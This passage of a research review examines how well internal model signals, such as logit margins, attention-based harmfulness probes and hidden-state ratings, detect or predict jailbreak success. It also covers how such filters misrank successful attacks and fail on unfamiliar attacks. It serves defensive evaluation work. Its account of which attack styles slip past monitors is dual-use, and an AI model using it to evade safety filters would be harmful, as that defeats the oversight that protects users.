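Several newer methods extend the effect of training further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains reasoning models, reports a large difference from the base model throughout responses to harmful requests. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally start the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer, where harmfulness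 is easier to detect from their hidden states than from those of ordinary tokens. Still, *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes the safety alignment of current models as shallow. As these methods become more successful, a refusal can come later in the answer, which makes a first-token margin less informative about it.

### One margin per token

Park and colleagues found that the margin before the answer was only a modest guide to attack success. Their method, Temporal Logit Observability (TLO), tracks the margin throughout the answer. At each step t, just before the model picks a token, TLO recomputes the margin Sₜ, which is again the average of the top compliance logits minus the average of the top refusal logits. A positive value favours compliance. The compliance list has 21 entries, such as "Sure", "Step 1" and "Tutorial", and the refusal list has 26, including "I cannot", "policy" and "illegal".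 TLO splits phrases into their component tokens and ignores the order, so a digit on its own can count towards compliance.

They summarize the resulting series in several ways. S₀ is the margin before the answer begins. Two other summaries average the margin over the first five tokens and over the whole recorded answer, typically about 64 tokens, or a few sentences. The crossing time is the first step at which the margin turns negative. For one harmful question to Mistral, the margin turned negative at token 5 under a multi-turn attack that failed, and at token 42 under a fictional scenario that succeeded.

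Park and colleagues applied this to the same 720 attack runs on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. None of these models writes out its reasoning before answering.

### Two axes, calibrated on finished attacks

Because raw margins are not comparable across models or prompt formats, Park and colleagues rescale them. For each combination of model and attack, they also ran 60 harmless requests in the same format as the attack. They then computed a relative position:

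RP = (mean for successful attacks − mean for all attacks) / (mean for harmless requests − mean for all attacks)

A value of 0 means successful attacks had the same average margin as all attacks, and a value of 1 means they had the same average margin as harmless requests. The first axis of the TLO plane is the relative position of S₀, and the second is the relative position of the average margin during the answer.

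For Llama under the fictional scenario, the mean margin before the answer was 4.43 for all attacks and 6.50 for harmless requests. Successful attacks had a relative position of 0.35, which corresponds to a mean margin of about 5.2. During the answer, the means were −0.11 for all attacks and 0.72 for harmless requests, and successful attacks had a relative position of 0.84, or a mean margin of about 0.6. The margins of successful attacks were therefore much closer to those of harmless requests during the answer than before it.

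The same attack succeeded about as often on Qwen (58.3%) as on Llama (55.0%), but Qwen's position was (0.14, 0.31) and Llama's was (0.35, 0.84). Park and colleagues conclude that two models can fail equally often while their margins change differently over the answer, a difference that can't be seen from the attack success rate alone. However, Qwen's position was not reliably different from (0, 0). Only seven of the twelve combinations had positions that were, and one of those seven is based on three successful attacks.

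The scale also has a built-in dependence on the success rate. The mean for all attacks includes the successful ones, so with a success rate of a,

mean for successes − mean for all attacks = (1 − a) × (mean for successes − mean for failures)

If 80% of attacks succeed, the numerator shrinks to a fifth of the real difference between successes and failures. Park and colleagues point this out and recommend the plane mainly for intermediate success rates. A more basic limit is that nobody can place a point on the plane until a judge has decided which attacks succeeded.

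### Separating successes from failures

The individual summaries do not need this calibration. Park and colleagues computed each summary's AUROC over all 720 runs and separately for each of the twelve combinations of model and attack. The last column gives the average of those twelve values.

| Reading | AUROC, all runs together | Average AUROC within combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Margin before the answer | 0.680 | 0.705 |
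| Average margin, first five tokens | 0.771 | 0.717 |
| Average margin, whole recorded answer | 0.758 | 0.750 |
| Crossing time | 0.784 | 0.679 |
| Search for refusal phrases in the text | 0.748 | 0.702 |

Across all runs, waiting five tokens helps, and the crossing time does best. A simple search for refusal phrases in the text does almost as well, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Within combinations of model and attack, the crossing time does slightly worse than both the phrase search and the margin before the answer. Part of its overall advantage therefore probably comes from distinguishing between models and attacks, rather than between successes and failures under the same attack. In the last column, only the average over the whole recorded answer does clearly better than the phrase search, and that average is available only after the model has written the text.

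Performance also varied widely. For GCG on Qwen, every reading in the table was between 0.51 and 0.55, barely better than guessing. A score measured over the whole answer from the refusal direction in the hidden states averaged 0.826 across the four models, compared with 0.744 for the average margin. The hidden states evidently contain information about the outcome that the two word lists don't capture.

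The average margin was positive in 263 of the 285 successful attacks, but also in half of the failed ones (216 of 435). An alarm triggered by a positive average would therefore catch 92% of the successes, but only 55% of its alarms would be correct, and 40% of all attacks succeeded anyway. Of the 241 attacks with a negative average, only 22 succeeded, so a negative average is more informative than a positive one.

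### Word lists, entropy and the size of the logits

The logit gap depends heavily on its word lists, so Park and colleagues tried five versions of their lists on 60 Llama prompts. The average margin during the answer had an AUROC of at least 0.964 with every version, including one with only five entries. They call this a sanity check because few of the 60 attacks succeeded, and an AUROC based on few successes can be high by chance.

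The check supports the ranking of prompts within one model but not the zero point. For the same prompts, the mean margin ranged across word lists from −2.6 to +4.0 before the answer and from −1.9 to +0.5 during it. The check did not cover the time at which the margin crosses zero, which could change considerably with a different word list.

Another 60-run test on Llama compared the margin with quantities that use no word list. The average margin had an AUROC of 0.932. Entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, scored 0.898, and the overall size of the logits scored 0.441. The size of the logits therefore does not explain the result, but the model's uncertainty might explain much of it. The sample is too small to establish that the margin is better than entropy.

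The subtraction seems to matter. In a test on eleven of the twelve combinations, the average margin had an AUROC of 0.787, while the refusal logits alone reached 0.622 and the compliance logits alone 0.518. The two sets of logits rise and fall together, and subtracting one from the other removes most of that shared movement.

### Stopping an answer in progress

Park and colleagues also tried using the margin as a defence. Their rule stops an answer and replaces it with a refusal unless the margin turns negative within the first five tokens. The overall attack success rate fell from 39.6% to 13.1%, but the effect varied by attack.

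| Attack | Success rate without the rule | Success rate with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional scenario | 57.9% | 3.3% |
| GCG | 43.8% | 18.8% |
| Multi-turn conversation | 17.1% | 17.1% |

The rule stopped none of the 41 successful multi-turn attacks, so the margin must have turned negative within five tokens in each. It also raised no false alarms on ordinary harmless questions, which implies that the margin turned negative early in those answers too. A negative margin is therefore not a reliable sign that the model is refusing, even though Park and colleagues describe it as refusal dominance.

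When harmless requests came in the same format as an attack, the rule wrongly stopped 46.0% of the answers. A stricter version that also checks the margin before the answer cut this to 12.6%, but it lowered the attack success rate by 17.1 percentage points instead of 26.5. None of these tests included attackers who deliberately manipulate the logits.

### Describing a failure and forecasting one

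A margin measured five tokens into an answer describes an attack already under way, since it depends on the attacker's prompt and the first words of the model's answer. That can be enough to stop the answer or to study how the attack unfolds. But a developer who wants to know how resistant a new model is before anyone has attacked it has no such measurements. Even S₀ requires the attacker's prompt, so it can at most forecast the outcome of an attack that someone has already written.

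Park and colleagues present TLO as a diagnostic that complements the attack success rate. They do not use it to rank models, but their averages allow a rough check of whether it could rank them.

| Model | Mean margin before the answer | Mean margin during the answer | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2.2 | −0.8 | 22.8% |
| Gemma | 4.6 | 0.7 | 30.0% |
| Mistral | 3.6 | 0.1 | 47.2% |
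| Qwen | 9.0 | 0.6 | 58.3% |

Each figure is an average over the three attacks. The margin before the answer ranks the models correctly except that it swaps Gemma and Mistral, but a random ordering of four models would do at least as well one time in six. The margin during the answer does worse because it ranks Gemma as the most compliant, although only Llama resisted more of the attacks. Measuring the margin throughout the answer described individual answers better, but it did not rank the models better in this small sample.

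## Harmfulness scores that rank successful attacks as safer

A logit margin measures a model's tendency to refuse. Many other internal scores rate a prompt's harmfulness by comparing the hidden states or attention it produces in the model with those produced by known harmful and harmless prompts. A developer can use such a score to block every prompt that scores too high. Researchers usually validate these scores by checking that they separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and many of the scores do so almost perfectly.

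Many jailbreak attempts fail, and developers mainly want a harmfulness filter to stop the ones that would work. Whether an attack works depends on more than how harmful the request is. Luo and colleagues tested whether a score trained to detect harmful requests also predicts which attacks succeed. On Llama-3.1-8B, successful attacks received lower harmfulness scores than failed ones.

### Two hundred goals, each asked twice

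The audit uses 100 harmful and 100 benign goals from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Each goal appears once as a plain request and once inside a wrapper, a fixed template like those jailbreakers use, such as a role-play scenario or a claim that the request is for academic research. Each of the five wrapper families covers 20 harmful and 20 benign goals. Because benign goals get the same wrappers, a score that only detects wrappers cannot separate harmful prompts from benign ones.

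Luo and colleagues then had the model answer the harmful prompts and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers. Each harmful prompt therefore has two independent labels, one for the intent of the request and one for the outcome of the attack.

Their main score is computed from attention. Existing attention-based detectors usually measure attention at a position that depends on the prompt, so a wrapper changes the position of the measurement as well as the content. To keep the position fixed, the researchers insert three artificial tokens into the system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of the input). They record how much the prompt's last token attends to these three in 20 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the parallel units that make up each layer's attention. A classifier trained on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 safe prompts from a different data set converts these measurements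 into a score between 0 and 1. It separated harmful from safe prompts with an AUROC of 0.985 on held-out prompts from that data set. The model wrote its answers without the inserted tokens, so the tokens cannot have affected the outcomes.

### More dangerous, but lower scores

| | Plain requests | Wrapped requests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that got a harmful answer | 5% | 27% |
| AUROC for intent (harmful against benign) | 0.936 | 0.803 |
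| AUROC for success (among harmful requests) | 0.128 | 0.220 |

Wrapping made the harmful requests more dangerous but lowered their harmfulness scores. The effects that Luo and colleagues report imply an average drop of about 0.22 for harmful requests and an average rise of about 0.03 for benign ones.

The 27 successful and 73 failed wrapped attacks form 1,971 pairs of one success and one failure. An AUROC of 0.220 means that the successful attack had the higher score in only about 22% of these pairs. The score is as informative about the outcome as one with an AUROC of 0.780, but anyone who takes a high score as a sign of danger would usually rank the failed attack as more dangerous.

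The reversal also appears among the plain requests, so the wrappers did not create it, though only five plain requests succeeded. Some of it may come from differences between wrapper families. If one family works well and happens to score low, successes will score low overall even if the score cannot separate successes from failures within each family. Only 15% of the pairs compare two prompts from the same family. When the researchers subtracted each family's average score, the AUROC for success rose to 0.333 (95% confidence interval 0.236 to 0.444). Successful attacks had the lower mean score in all five families, although three families had only two successes each.

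Prompt length could also matter, because a long wrapper draws attention away from the system prompt. Wrapping cut the total attention to the system prompt from 0.383 to 0.225. A classifier retrained on readings that correct for this had an AUROC for success of 0.351. Both corrections weaken the reversal but don't remove it.

A fairly ordinary explanation for what remains is that developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so a model should be most likely to refuse the requests it most clearly recognises as harmful. Among harmful prompts, a high score would then predict a refusal. Luo and colleagues offer a looser hypothesis, that wrapping weakens the features the score measures and separately changes the processes that govern compliance, but they say they cannot identify the cause from their audit.

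*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) provides some evidence for the ordinary explanation. It tests an attack that supplies the opening words of the model's answer. In a weakened form of the attack, the model refused 41 requests and complied with 29. A harmfulness probe tended to score the refused requests higher, and separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.72. At full strength, the attack succeeded on 95% to 100% of requests on four small models. On one of them, the answered requests scored 0.975 on average, against 0.966 for the refused ones. The attack doesn't change the prompt, so it cannot change a score that the probe reads from the prompt. The relation between harmfulness score and attack success therefore seems to be negative when the outcome still depends on the model's tendency to refuse, and to disappear when the attack overrides that tendency. The evidence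 for the negative relation is modest, since the weakened test had only 70 requests.

### Other ways of reading the model

Luo and colleagues repeated the test with four other internal scores, and with Llama Guard 3 reading the prompt instead of the answer.

| What the score reads | AUROC for intent, plain | AUROC for intent, wrapped | AUROC for success, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the three learned tokens | 0.936 | 0.803 | 0.220 |
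| Attention to three rare ordinary tokens | 0.961 | 0.760 | 0.195 |
| Attention at the same place, nothing inserted | 0.945 | 0.751 | 0.149 |
| Attention to the whole system prompt | 0.956 | 0.828 | 0.145 |
| Refusal and affirmation logits | 0.894 | 0.782 | 0.248 |
| Llama Guard 3, reading the prompt | 0.875 | 0.840 | 0.507 |

For all five internal scores, the whole confidence interval for success lies below 0.5, so inserting tokens does not explain the reversal. Llama Guard, a separate model, flagged successful and failed attacks about equally often. The system-prompt and logit scores are loose adaptations of two published detectors, AttentionDefense and HiddenDetect, and the researchers warn against treating the results as tests of the originals.

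The logit score resembles Li and Liu's refusal–affirmation gap but differs in three ways. It takes the difference between the average logits of eight refusal words and six affirmation words, whereas the gap uses only the top token from each list. It computes this difference at every layer, not just after the last one. A classifier trained on harmfulness labels then combines the layers, so the 0.248 applies to the classifier rather than to the logit difference itself.

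The two scores also signal danger in opposite directions. A high refusal-logit score is meant to flag a dangerous prompt, while Li and Liu expect an attack to work when the gap is small. If successful attacks show weaker signs of refusal in the logits, that would fit Li and Liu's prediction. The result counts against using high refusal-logit scores to flag dangerous prompts, but it leaves open whether a small gap can identify the harmful requests that a model will answer.

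### How far the reversal extends

Only 27 attacks succeeded, so the confidence interval for the main result is wide, from 0.109 to 0.343. Sampling five answers to each prompt instead of taking the most probable one made little difference. The AUROC for success stayed between 0.202 and 0.252 under three definitions of success.

They also computed the score on each of two other models and compared it with that model's own answers. On Qwen2.5-7B the AUROC for success was 0.078, based on ten successes. On Mistral-7B it was 0.470, about the same as guessing, so a developer can't assume that the reversal will appear in every model. Mistral complied with 68 of the 100 plain harmful requests and 70 of the wrapped ones, so the wrappers hardly affected how often it complied. Luo and colleagues therefore regard the Mistral result as uninformative about attacks that turn a refusal into an answer. The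 result also fits the explanation that recognition leads to refusal, because recognition can have little effect on the outcome in a model that seldom refuses.

Results were similar for seven published attacks on Llama, most of them automated searches. The AUROC for success ranged from 0.19 to 0.48 with Llama Guard as the judge and from 0.21 to 0.54 with Qwen3-14B. A pooled estimate was 0.313, with an interval of 0.212 to 0.422. The AUROC was 0.359 on 350 prompts from WildJailbreak, a more varied collection of jailbreaks.

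The audit has 23 such results, counting every combination of model or attack with a score or judge. Twelve have intervals entirely below 0.5, and none has an interval entirely above it. All 23 draw on the same 200 goals. The researchers estimate that they are equivalent to about 2.5 independent results, and chose not to run a test that would treat all 23 as independent.

All the outcome labels come from automated judges, which often disagree. For one attack that uses a language model to rewrite requests, Llama Guard counted 52 successes in 100 and Qwen3 counted seven. Across three judges, chance-corrected agreement on the published attacks was about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement. The main result depends less on the choice of judge. Qwen3 accepted 14 of the 27 successes on the wrapped prompts and added none, but the AUROC for success under its labels was still 0.220. The reversal is well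 supported for Llama-3.1-8B under these wrappers, and likely but less certain for other attacks on that model.

### What a filter would stop

Luo and colleagues tested the practical effect of the reversal by using benign prompts to set a threshold, then applying it to the 100 wrapped harmful prompts.

| Intended false positive rate | Actual rate | Failed attacks blocked | Successful attacks blocked |
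|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.7% | 31 of 73 (42.5%) | 4 of 27 (14.8%) |
| 10% | 11.1% | 59 of 73 (80.8%) | 8 of 27 (29.6%) |

At the 5% setting, the filter blocks 35 harmful prompts, but 31 of them would not have produced a harmful answer anyway. A developer who counted blocked harmful prompts would report that the filter stops 35% of attacks, even though it reduces harmful answers by only 15%, from 27 to 23.

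At the same 5.7% false positive rate, the filter still stops about 2.6 times as many of the 27 successful attacks as random blocking, which would stop one or two.

Of the 65 prompts that pass the filter, 23 (35%) get a harmful answer, compared with 27% before filtering. The rate rises even though the filter reduces the number of harmful answers, because it removes an even larger share of the failed attacks. Passing the filter is therefore no sign that a harmful prompt is less likely to work. This set contains only harmful requests, but when the researchers added an equal number of wrapped benign prompts, the harmful share of what passed was only 0.7 percentage points higher than under random filtering, instead of 8.4.

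The reversed ranking also accounts for only part of the leakage. At the 5% setting, the researchers estimate that 24% of the leakage comes from the reversed ranking, 23% from wrappers lowering scores in general, and 53% from requests that the filter would have missed even without a wrapper. At the 10% setting, the reversed ranking's share rises to 53%, because the looser threshold catches most of the failed attacks but still misses most of the successful ones. At the stricter 1% setting, the filter blocked nothing because the threshold was above every score in the test.

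### Training on success instead

The internal readings might contain no information about success, or the classifier might have learned to ignore it because it was trained on harmfulness labels. To find out, Luo and colleagues trained a new classifier on the same attention readings with the outcomes as labels. They tested it only on goals it had not seen in training.

The classifier predicted success among the wrapped harmful prompts with an AUROC of 0.930. With randomly shuffled labels, the AUROC was 0.497, close to chance, as expected if the method leaks no labels. A baseline that knew how often each wrapper family succeeded scored 0.156 lower, so the classifier had learned more than which wrappers work. On prompts from a wrapper family left out of training, its AUROC was 0.875. The readings evidently contain information about success, and training on harmfulness labels had made the score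 rank successful attacks as safer.

If this classifier also blocked 35 of the 100 wrapped harmful prompts, about four successful attacks would get through instead of 23. This comparison holds constant the number of harmful prompts blocked but not the number of benign prompts blocked, so it illustrates how much information is available but is weak evidence of how a deployed filter would perform.

On WildJailbreak the AUROC was lower, at 0.725. A simple model that counts the words in each prompt reached 0.651 without using internal readings, achieving about two-thirds of the improvement over guessing. The advantage of the internal readings over word counts was statistically reliable but could be as small as 0.016. The wrapped-prompt figures are also less certain than they look, because Qwen3's stricter labels reduce 0.930 to 0.883 and leave too few successes to show whether the classifier predicts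 anything beyond the wrapper family.

### Probes that fail on unfamiliar attacks

The five wrapper families are all short pieces of text around an unaltered request, so leaving one out is a mild test. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tried a harder one. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, producing more than 10,000 prompts. The methods included altered spellings, long series of examples and instructions about how to begin the answer. They ran the prompts on five open models and trained probes to predict success from the hidden state of each prompt's last token.

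The probes' accuracy on attack methods seen in training was above 80% for three models and at least 70% for the other two. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers then held each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. Accuracy on the held-out method was often below 50% and typically averaged under 70%, and few probes exceeded 80%. The probes transferred better only on a Mistral model with little safety training.

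Accuracy below 50% may mean that a probe ranked the new attacks backwards, or that the new method shifted every prompt's score in the same direction, so that a fixed threshold fails even though the ranking is still correct. Either way, a developer who trained such a probe on last year's attacks could not rely on its predictions for a new attack. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt, but they acknowledge that a universal feature might exist that their probes could not find.

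In an earlier study, *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) found more in common between attacks. They computed the average change that each type of attack makes to the hidden states of four chat models. They then subtracted one type's change from the hidden states while the model processed successful attacks of many types. Whichever type the change came from, the average success rate fell from 100% to below 14%. Subtracting a random vector of the same length lowered it only to between 57% and 71%.

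These findings are compatible, because Ball and colleagues built their vectors by comparing prompts with and without an attack, not successful attacks with failed ones. A component that all attacks share can help stop them without predicting which will work. Ball and colleagues also found that most of the successful attacks lowered a harmfulness score, but the size of the drop did not track success rates, so it is a poor measure of how strong an attack is. The two types of attack with the largest drops were not the most successful. One of them worked on only 33% of requests to Vicuna 13B, while the most successful type worked on 97%.

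In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason why probes transfer badly. They measured harmfulness and refusal as separate directions in the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B and looked at three types of successful jailbreaks.

| Type of attack | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning the model a persona | Present | Suppressed |
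| Automated rewriting of the request | Suppressed | Present |
| Disguising the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

A probe that learned from persona attacks to associate success with a weak refusal signal would misjudge the rewritten requests, which succeed even though the refusal signal is present. Three attack types are too few to show that this caused the failures Kirch and colleagues observed. Chua and colleagues measured both signals again during the first 32 tokens of the answer and found that they had returned strongly for the persona and rewriting attacks and more weakly for the disguised ones. A monitor that checks the answer as the model writes it could therefore catch some harmful content that a prompt score misses.

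### Signals that survive a successful attack

A detector could use any harmfulness signals that an attack leaves in place. Yin, Han and Li looked for such signals in Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026, ICML oral). They started with about 10,000 attacks and kept only those that succeeded on a request the model otherwise refused, which left 176 for Llama-3 and 378 for Llama-2. They measured how much each attention head's output contributes to the refusal direction.

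Under attack, some heads, mostly in the earliest layers, contributed much less, while others, mostly in the middle layers, contributed more. To test the first group, the researchers suppressed some of its heads in Llama-3 while the model processed plain harmful requests, nearly all of which it normally refuses. Suppressing eight of these heads raised the attack success rate to 95%, compared with only 4% for 21 heads chosen at random. An attack can thus succeed by disabling a small part of the model while much of the harmfulness signal remains.

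Successful attacks do weaken the signal, however. Across the middle-layer heads, average activation under a successful attack was 72% of its level for the plain request in Llama-3 and 56% in Llama-2. This helps reconcile the result with the reversal, because a signal can fall enough to distinguish the attacks that work yet stay well above its level for benign prompts. Yin and colleagues studied only successful attacks in this part of their work, so it is unknown whether those attacks weaken the signal more than failed ones do.

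They then built a detector that combines the internal readings that best separate harmful from benign prompts, without training a classifier. Using readings from Llama-3-8B, it had an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.888 across ten test sets, compared with 0.880 for WildGuard, a model trained specifically to detect harmful content. The detector scored lower on some other models, including 0.752 on Llama-2-7B. The test labels mark whether a prompt is harmful, not whether an attack succeeded, so the results are evidence that the detector can recognise harmful requests, but not that it measures resistance to jailbreaks.

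If a filter catches nearly every harmful request, it stops successful attacks along with failed ones, and how it ranks the two hardly matters. The reversed ranking matters when detection is incomplete, because the requests the filter misses are then disproportionately the ones that work.

### Recognising harmful requests in new data

Detectors often miss harmful inputs that are unlike their training data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for harmful inputs were more than 98% accurate on prompts from their own data sets but lost 15 to 99 percentage points of accuracy on prompts from others. Such large losses suggest the probes had learned superficial patterns in the wording.

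The main score in the audit transferred to new data better as a ranking than with a fixed threshold. When computed from all the attention heads, its AUROC for intent fell from 0.985 on familiar data to 0.850 on WildJailbreak. With a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on familiar benign prompts, the score caught only 3% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts. A threshold chosen with knowledge of the new data would have caught 25%.

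Luo and colleagues also show how easily a test can overstate detection. When they encoded harmful prompts as scrambled text and left the benign ones readable, the internal score for intent reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89. A crude statistic that measures only how evenly a prompt uses different characters reached 0.997 or above. When they encoded the benign prompts as well, the internal score's AUROC dropped to between 0.50 and 0.52, because it had been detecting the encoding rather than the intent.

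David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, improved detection on data sets left out of training by adding a short instruction after the user's message. The instruction asked the model to classify the message, and they read the probe at the end of it. This raised the average AUROC by about 0.04 on a Llama model and 0.03 on a Gemma model, with larger gains where the probe had been weakest. It made little difference on a Qwen model, whose probe already scored close to the maximum. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels A and B improved the ranking about as much as asking it to choose between "malicious" and "benign". The improvement is therefore not evidence that the probe measures harmfulness itself any better, and they do not claim that it does.

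## Rating whole models from hidden states and internal graphs

Luo and colleagues tested harmfulness scores for individual prompts. A developer choosing between two models, or two checkpoints from one training run, needs a rating for each model. Some researchers compute one by running many prompts through a model and summarising its hidden states.

### From hidden states to one rating

*N-GLARE* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to rate a model without having it generate text. The method uses four kinds of conversation: ordinary ones, jailbreaks, the same harmful requests stated plainly, and copies of the jailbreaks with the assistant's replies replaced by a fixed refusal. The computation has four steps.

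1. Just before each reply, record the last token's hidden state in every layer, and average these states within the lower, middle and upper layers. Over a conversation, the averages trace a path. For a single prompt, the model reads longer and longer portions of it instead.
2. Find the few directions along which hidden states from ordinary conversations vary most. These directions span a "benign" subspace. The part of a hidden state h that lies outside the subspace is its residual, r.
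3. At each point, compute the turning angle between the path's next step and the residual. An angle below 90° means that the path is moving further from the benign subspace.
4. Cut the conversations into slices, from start to finish. In each slice, compare the angles from two kinds of conversation.

The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions of angles, P and Q:

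JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. JS is 0 if the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, ln 2 or about 0.69, if they don't overlap. Adding up the slices and averaging over the three groups of layers gives the separability S of the two kinds of conversation. The final rating is the average of two ratios:

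rating = ½ × S(jailbreak, ordinary) / S(plain harmful, ordinary) + ½ × smallest slice of S(jailbreak, refused) / largest slice of S(jailbreak, refused)

The first ratio is high when jailbreaks differ from ordinary conversation almost as much as openly harmful requests do. The second is high when a jailbreak stays about equally distinct from its refused copy throughout the conversation. Lin and colleagues treat high values of both as signs of safety. The second is debatable, since one might expect a model that resists a jailbreak to process it much like the refused copy.

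### How well the ratings match red-teaming

Lin and colleagues report tests on more than 40 models and 20 red-teaming strategies, using less than 1% of the tokens and running time that red-teaming needs. Part of the token saving comes from counting one pass over an example as a single token, however long the example is. They also take their jailbreak conversations from existing data sets, so they don't count the computation needed to create the attacks. Even so, processing a conversation takes much less computation than having three models attack, answer and judge.

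They measure agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They chart τ for pools of different sizes and describe it as near-perfect for selected subsets and consistently high for larger pools.

Their published table of results suggests much weaker agreement. Across 34 of its 36 models, τ between the rating and the table's general safety score is about 0.12. This means the two measures rank 56% of model pairs in the same order, which could easily happen by chance. Among the seven sizes of Qwen2.5, τ is higher, at about 0.62. Lin and colleagues may have normalised the scores in their charts differently, but the table gives little support for using the rating to compare models from different families. Six of its models illustrate the problem.

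| Model | Internal rating | Average over 21 red-teaming tests (100 is safest) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.57 | 79 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.08 | 83 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.16 | 87 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.62 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37 | 63 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.59 | 86 |

The rating identifies the safer model in the Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 pairs but not in the Llama-3 pair. Llama-3-8B has the lowest rating in the table, although its red-teaming average is among the highest.

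A new type of attack could also change the order. Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-72B have nearly equal averages, but Llama scores 80 and Qwen 11 on one attack, while on another they score 21 and 83. No single rating can order them correctly for both attacks. Lin and colleagues tested a milder change by rating ten models on four different sets of multi-turn jailbreak conversations. The average τ between the resulting orders was 0.54, so changing the data set reversed the order of about 23% of model pairs. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends combining repeatable test suites with held-out attacks, which would show how well such a ranking holds for attacks outside the test suite.

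The prompts used for the rating do not seem to be copies of the red-teaming attacks, most of which are single-turn templates or automated searches, and this counts in the test's favour. But Lin and colleagues do not describe choosing the ratios, their equal weights or the number of slices on one set of models and testing them on another. If they chose these settings after seeing the same models' red-teaming results, the agreement they report would be too high.

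The method may work better for tracking one model through training. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a base model to prefer safe answers in some runs and harmful ones in others. Separability rose and fell with the refusal rate, and in 74% of one group of safety-training runs it changed before the refusal rate did, typically by about four training steps. They call this an early warning of declining safety, but separability did not consistently change before the share of unsafe answers did. It changed first in 45% of runs and later in 48%.

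### Related models are not independent tests

Judging by their names, 10 of the 36 models in the table are Qwen models or derivatives made by distillation, which here means training a Qwen model on another model's outputs. Nine are Llama models or their derivatives, and six are Gemma models. Models in a family share an architecture, much of their training, and often a tokenizer, and a derivative also starts from its parent's weights. If one Qwen model has an unusual internal geometry and resists attacks well, its relatives may share both traits, and each will look like new evidence that the geometry predicts resistance.

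Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this. If n cases come in groups of m, and cases in the same group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of cases is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 36 models in six families of six and a correlation of 0.5 within each family, the effective number of independent models is 36 / 3.5, or about ten. At the usual 5% level, a τ of about 0.23 is significantly different from zero for 36 independent models, but for ten, τ must be about 0.5. A p-value that treats all 36 models as independent therefore overstates the evidence.

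Researchers can deal with this by reporting agreement within and between families separately, or by leaving a whole family out when they choose settings. They can also check whether a rating predicts better than the family name does. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) includes a baseline of this kind, which predicts a model's attack success rate from the average for the same provider's other models.

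### Predicting attack success from answers alone

Helm, Liu and Yang compare models using only their answers and no internal quantities, despite the word "geometry" in their title. They send the same prompts to every model through a commercial service, so they can include closed models such as GPT-4o. A separate text-embedding model turns each answer into a vector, and two models are close together if their answers to the same prompts have similar vectors. They then predict a new model's attack success rate from the known rates of nearby models.

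They measured 79 models on 2,622 attack prompts. In each of 200 random splits, they treated the results for 50 models as known and predicted those for the other 29, aiming to find the most susceptible quarter. With 50 prompts per new model, their combined method reached an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.94. This metric averages precision across recall levels, and guessing would score about 0.25.

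The combined method also counts how many of the 50 prompts succeed, and this count had 84% of the weight. Adding the geometry reduced the average error by only 0.3 percentage points compared with counting alone. With only five prompts, when the count is very noisy, adding the geometry reduced the error by about five points. With five or more prompts, the combined method also beat the same-provider baseline. However, the random splits often put models from the same provider on both sides, so the result is weaker evidence about a model from an entirely new provider.

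These results set a practical standard for internal ratings. A developer can easily run 50 attack prompts, so an internal rating of a finished model has to outperform a count of those 50 outcomes or be available when there is no such count.

Helm and colleagues also grouped 82 models from 24 providers by their answers. The best division had three clusters, of 67, 12 and 3 models. The clusters were only weakly separated, so they don't show that the sample contains just three kinds of model, but the 82 models are clearly not independent cases.

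In another experiment, they gave one small Gemma model 100 different system prompts. The attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80%, although the weights never changed. A rating therefore applies to a model in a particular configuration, and a developer who changes the system prompt has to recompute it.

### Danger recognition in compressed models

Developers also change the weights themselves. Quantization stores them with fewer bits to save memory, which slightly alters the model's computation. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for checking whether such changes make a model worse at recognizing danger.

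Their protocol uses the Jacobian lens, a recent technique that estimates which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to produce later. At the last token of the prompt, they take the top 100 words in each layer, count those on a fixed list of 170 safety-related words such as "illegal" and "dangerous", and add up the counts across layers. The model's SafetyAUC is the AUROC of this total for separating harmful requests from harmless ones with alarming wording. SafetyAUC compares prompts only within a model, which reduces the tokenizer problem that affects raw logit gaps.

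The test used 313 harmful and 320 harmless requests, all asked directly. A grading model scored the answers to the harmful ones.

| Model | SafetyAUC | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 0.976 | 34.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-4B with refusal removed | 0.593 | 90.4% |

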